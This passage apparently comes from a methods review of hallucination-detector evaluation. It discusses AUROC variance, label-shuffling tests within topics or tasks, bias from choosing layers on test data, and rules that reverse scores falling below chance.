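The AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.026 on a test set with 250 examples of each class, so an AUROC of 0.60 would be clear evidence of a signal. With 10 hallucinations among 800 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.092, and a detector that guesses at random would score 0.60 or more about one time in seven.

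Thirty shuffles also can't give a p-value below 1/31, or 0.032. That is too high for a study with many comparisons, such as the 25 above, where the smallest p-value has to be below 0.002. Darshan and colleagues used 2,000 shuffles, which allow p-values down to 0.0005.

If a detector trained on shuffled labels still beats chance, information about the test labels has leaked into the procedure. Darshan and colleagues report that their detector fell to chance in this test.

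Neither kind of shuffle reveals a topic shortcut if it mixes labels from different topics. In the chemistry and geography example, such a shuffle spreads the hallucinations evenly over both topics, so the topic-only detector scores about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Its real score of 0.80 is more than eight standard deviations higher, so the test indicates a very strong signal.

Shuffling the labels within each topic solves this. Chemistry still has 80 hallucinations and geography 20, and only their positions within each topic change. The topic-only detector then scores 0.80 in every shuffle, the same as its real score, so the p-value is 1. A detector that also ranked 70% of same-topic pairs correctly would score 0.86, about four standard deviations above the shuffled scores.

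The per-task scores for ReDeEP on Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers allow the same calculation. Its pooled AUROC of 0.73 is more than eight standard deviations above what shuffling across all 450 answers would give, but only about two above what shuffling within each of the three tasks would give. Most of the apparent evidence for the detector therefore came from differences in hallucination rates between tasks.

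The same approach works for answer length, by shuffling labels among answers of similar length.

### Settings chosen on the test data

Reporting the best of several layers overstates a probe's score, and this bias grows with the standard error of each layer's score. If five layers are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary independently, the best of the five will be too high by about 1.16 standard errors on average. The bias is then 0.035 with 80 hallucinations among 800 outputs and 0.10 with 10. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.8 between the layers' measured AUROCs, it would be about 0.016 and 0.044. Bootstrapping only the selected layer's scores doesn't correct the bias, because the selection has already happened.

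Liu and colleagues tested a system that passes uncertain cases from one judge to the next. They tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the best one for each type of hallucination, which they warn makes the result optimistic. To measure how optimistic, they also chose the settings on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The same check would also work for choosing a probe's layer, but it tests the probe on new topics only if all the items on a topic stay in the same fifth.

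The direction of a score can be a setting too, because for some detectors researchers have to decide whether high values indicate a hallucination. Li and colleagues choose the direction on the full test set before they resample it. None of the AUROCs in their tables is below 0.50, which suggests that their rule reverses any score that would otherwise fall below chance.

A rule that reverses scores below 0.5 raises the average score of useless detectors. On a test set with 10 examples of one class and 23 of the other, a random detector would have an average AUROC of 0.59 instead of 0.50. On 154 answers, half of them hallucinations, it would average 0.54, and on 1,964 answers 0.51. The rule doesn't affect good probes, because scores such as 0.86 are well above 0.5. But it may explain part of the lead over chance when a detector averages only 0.57 over many datasets, as CCS does on Llama 3.2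 3B.

Faujdar and Kadvani instead fixed every score's direction in advance and chose the thresholds on 1,000 separate validation examples per task. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.469 on summaries, with an interval from 0.442 to 0.493, and they report this result without reversing the score to bring it above 0.5.

A reversed score is sometimes a real finding. The variance score that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.27, and they note that reversing it would give 0.73. With 817 examples of each class, 0.27 is about 16 standard deviations below chance, so luck can't explain it. But they needed labels to see that the score was backwards. Someone who used it on similar questions without labelled examples would have flagged mostly correct answers.
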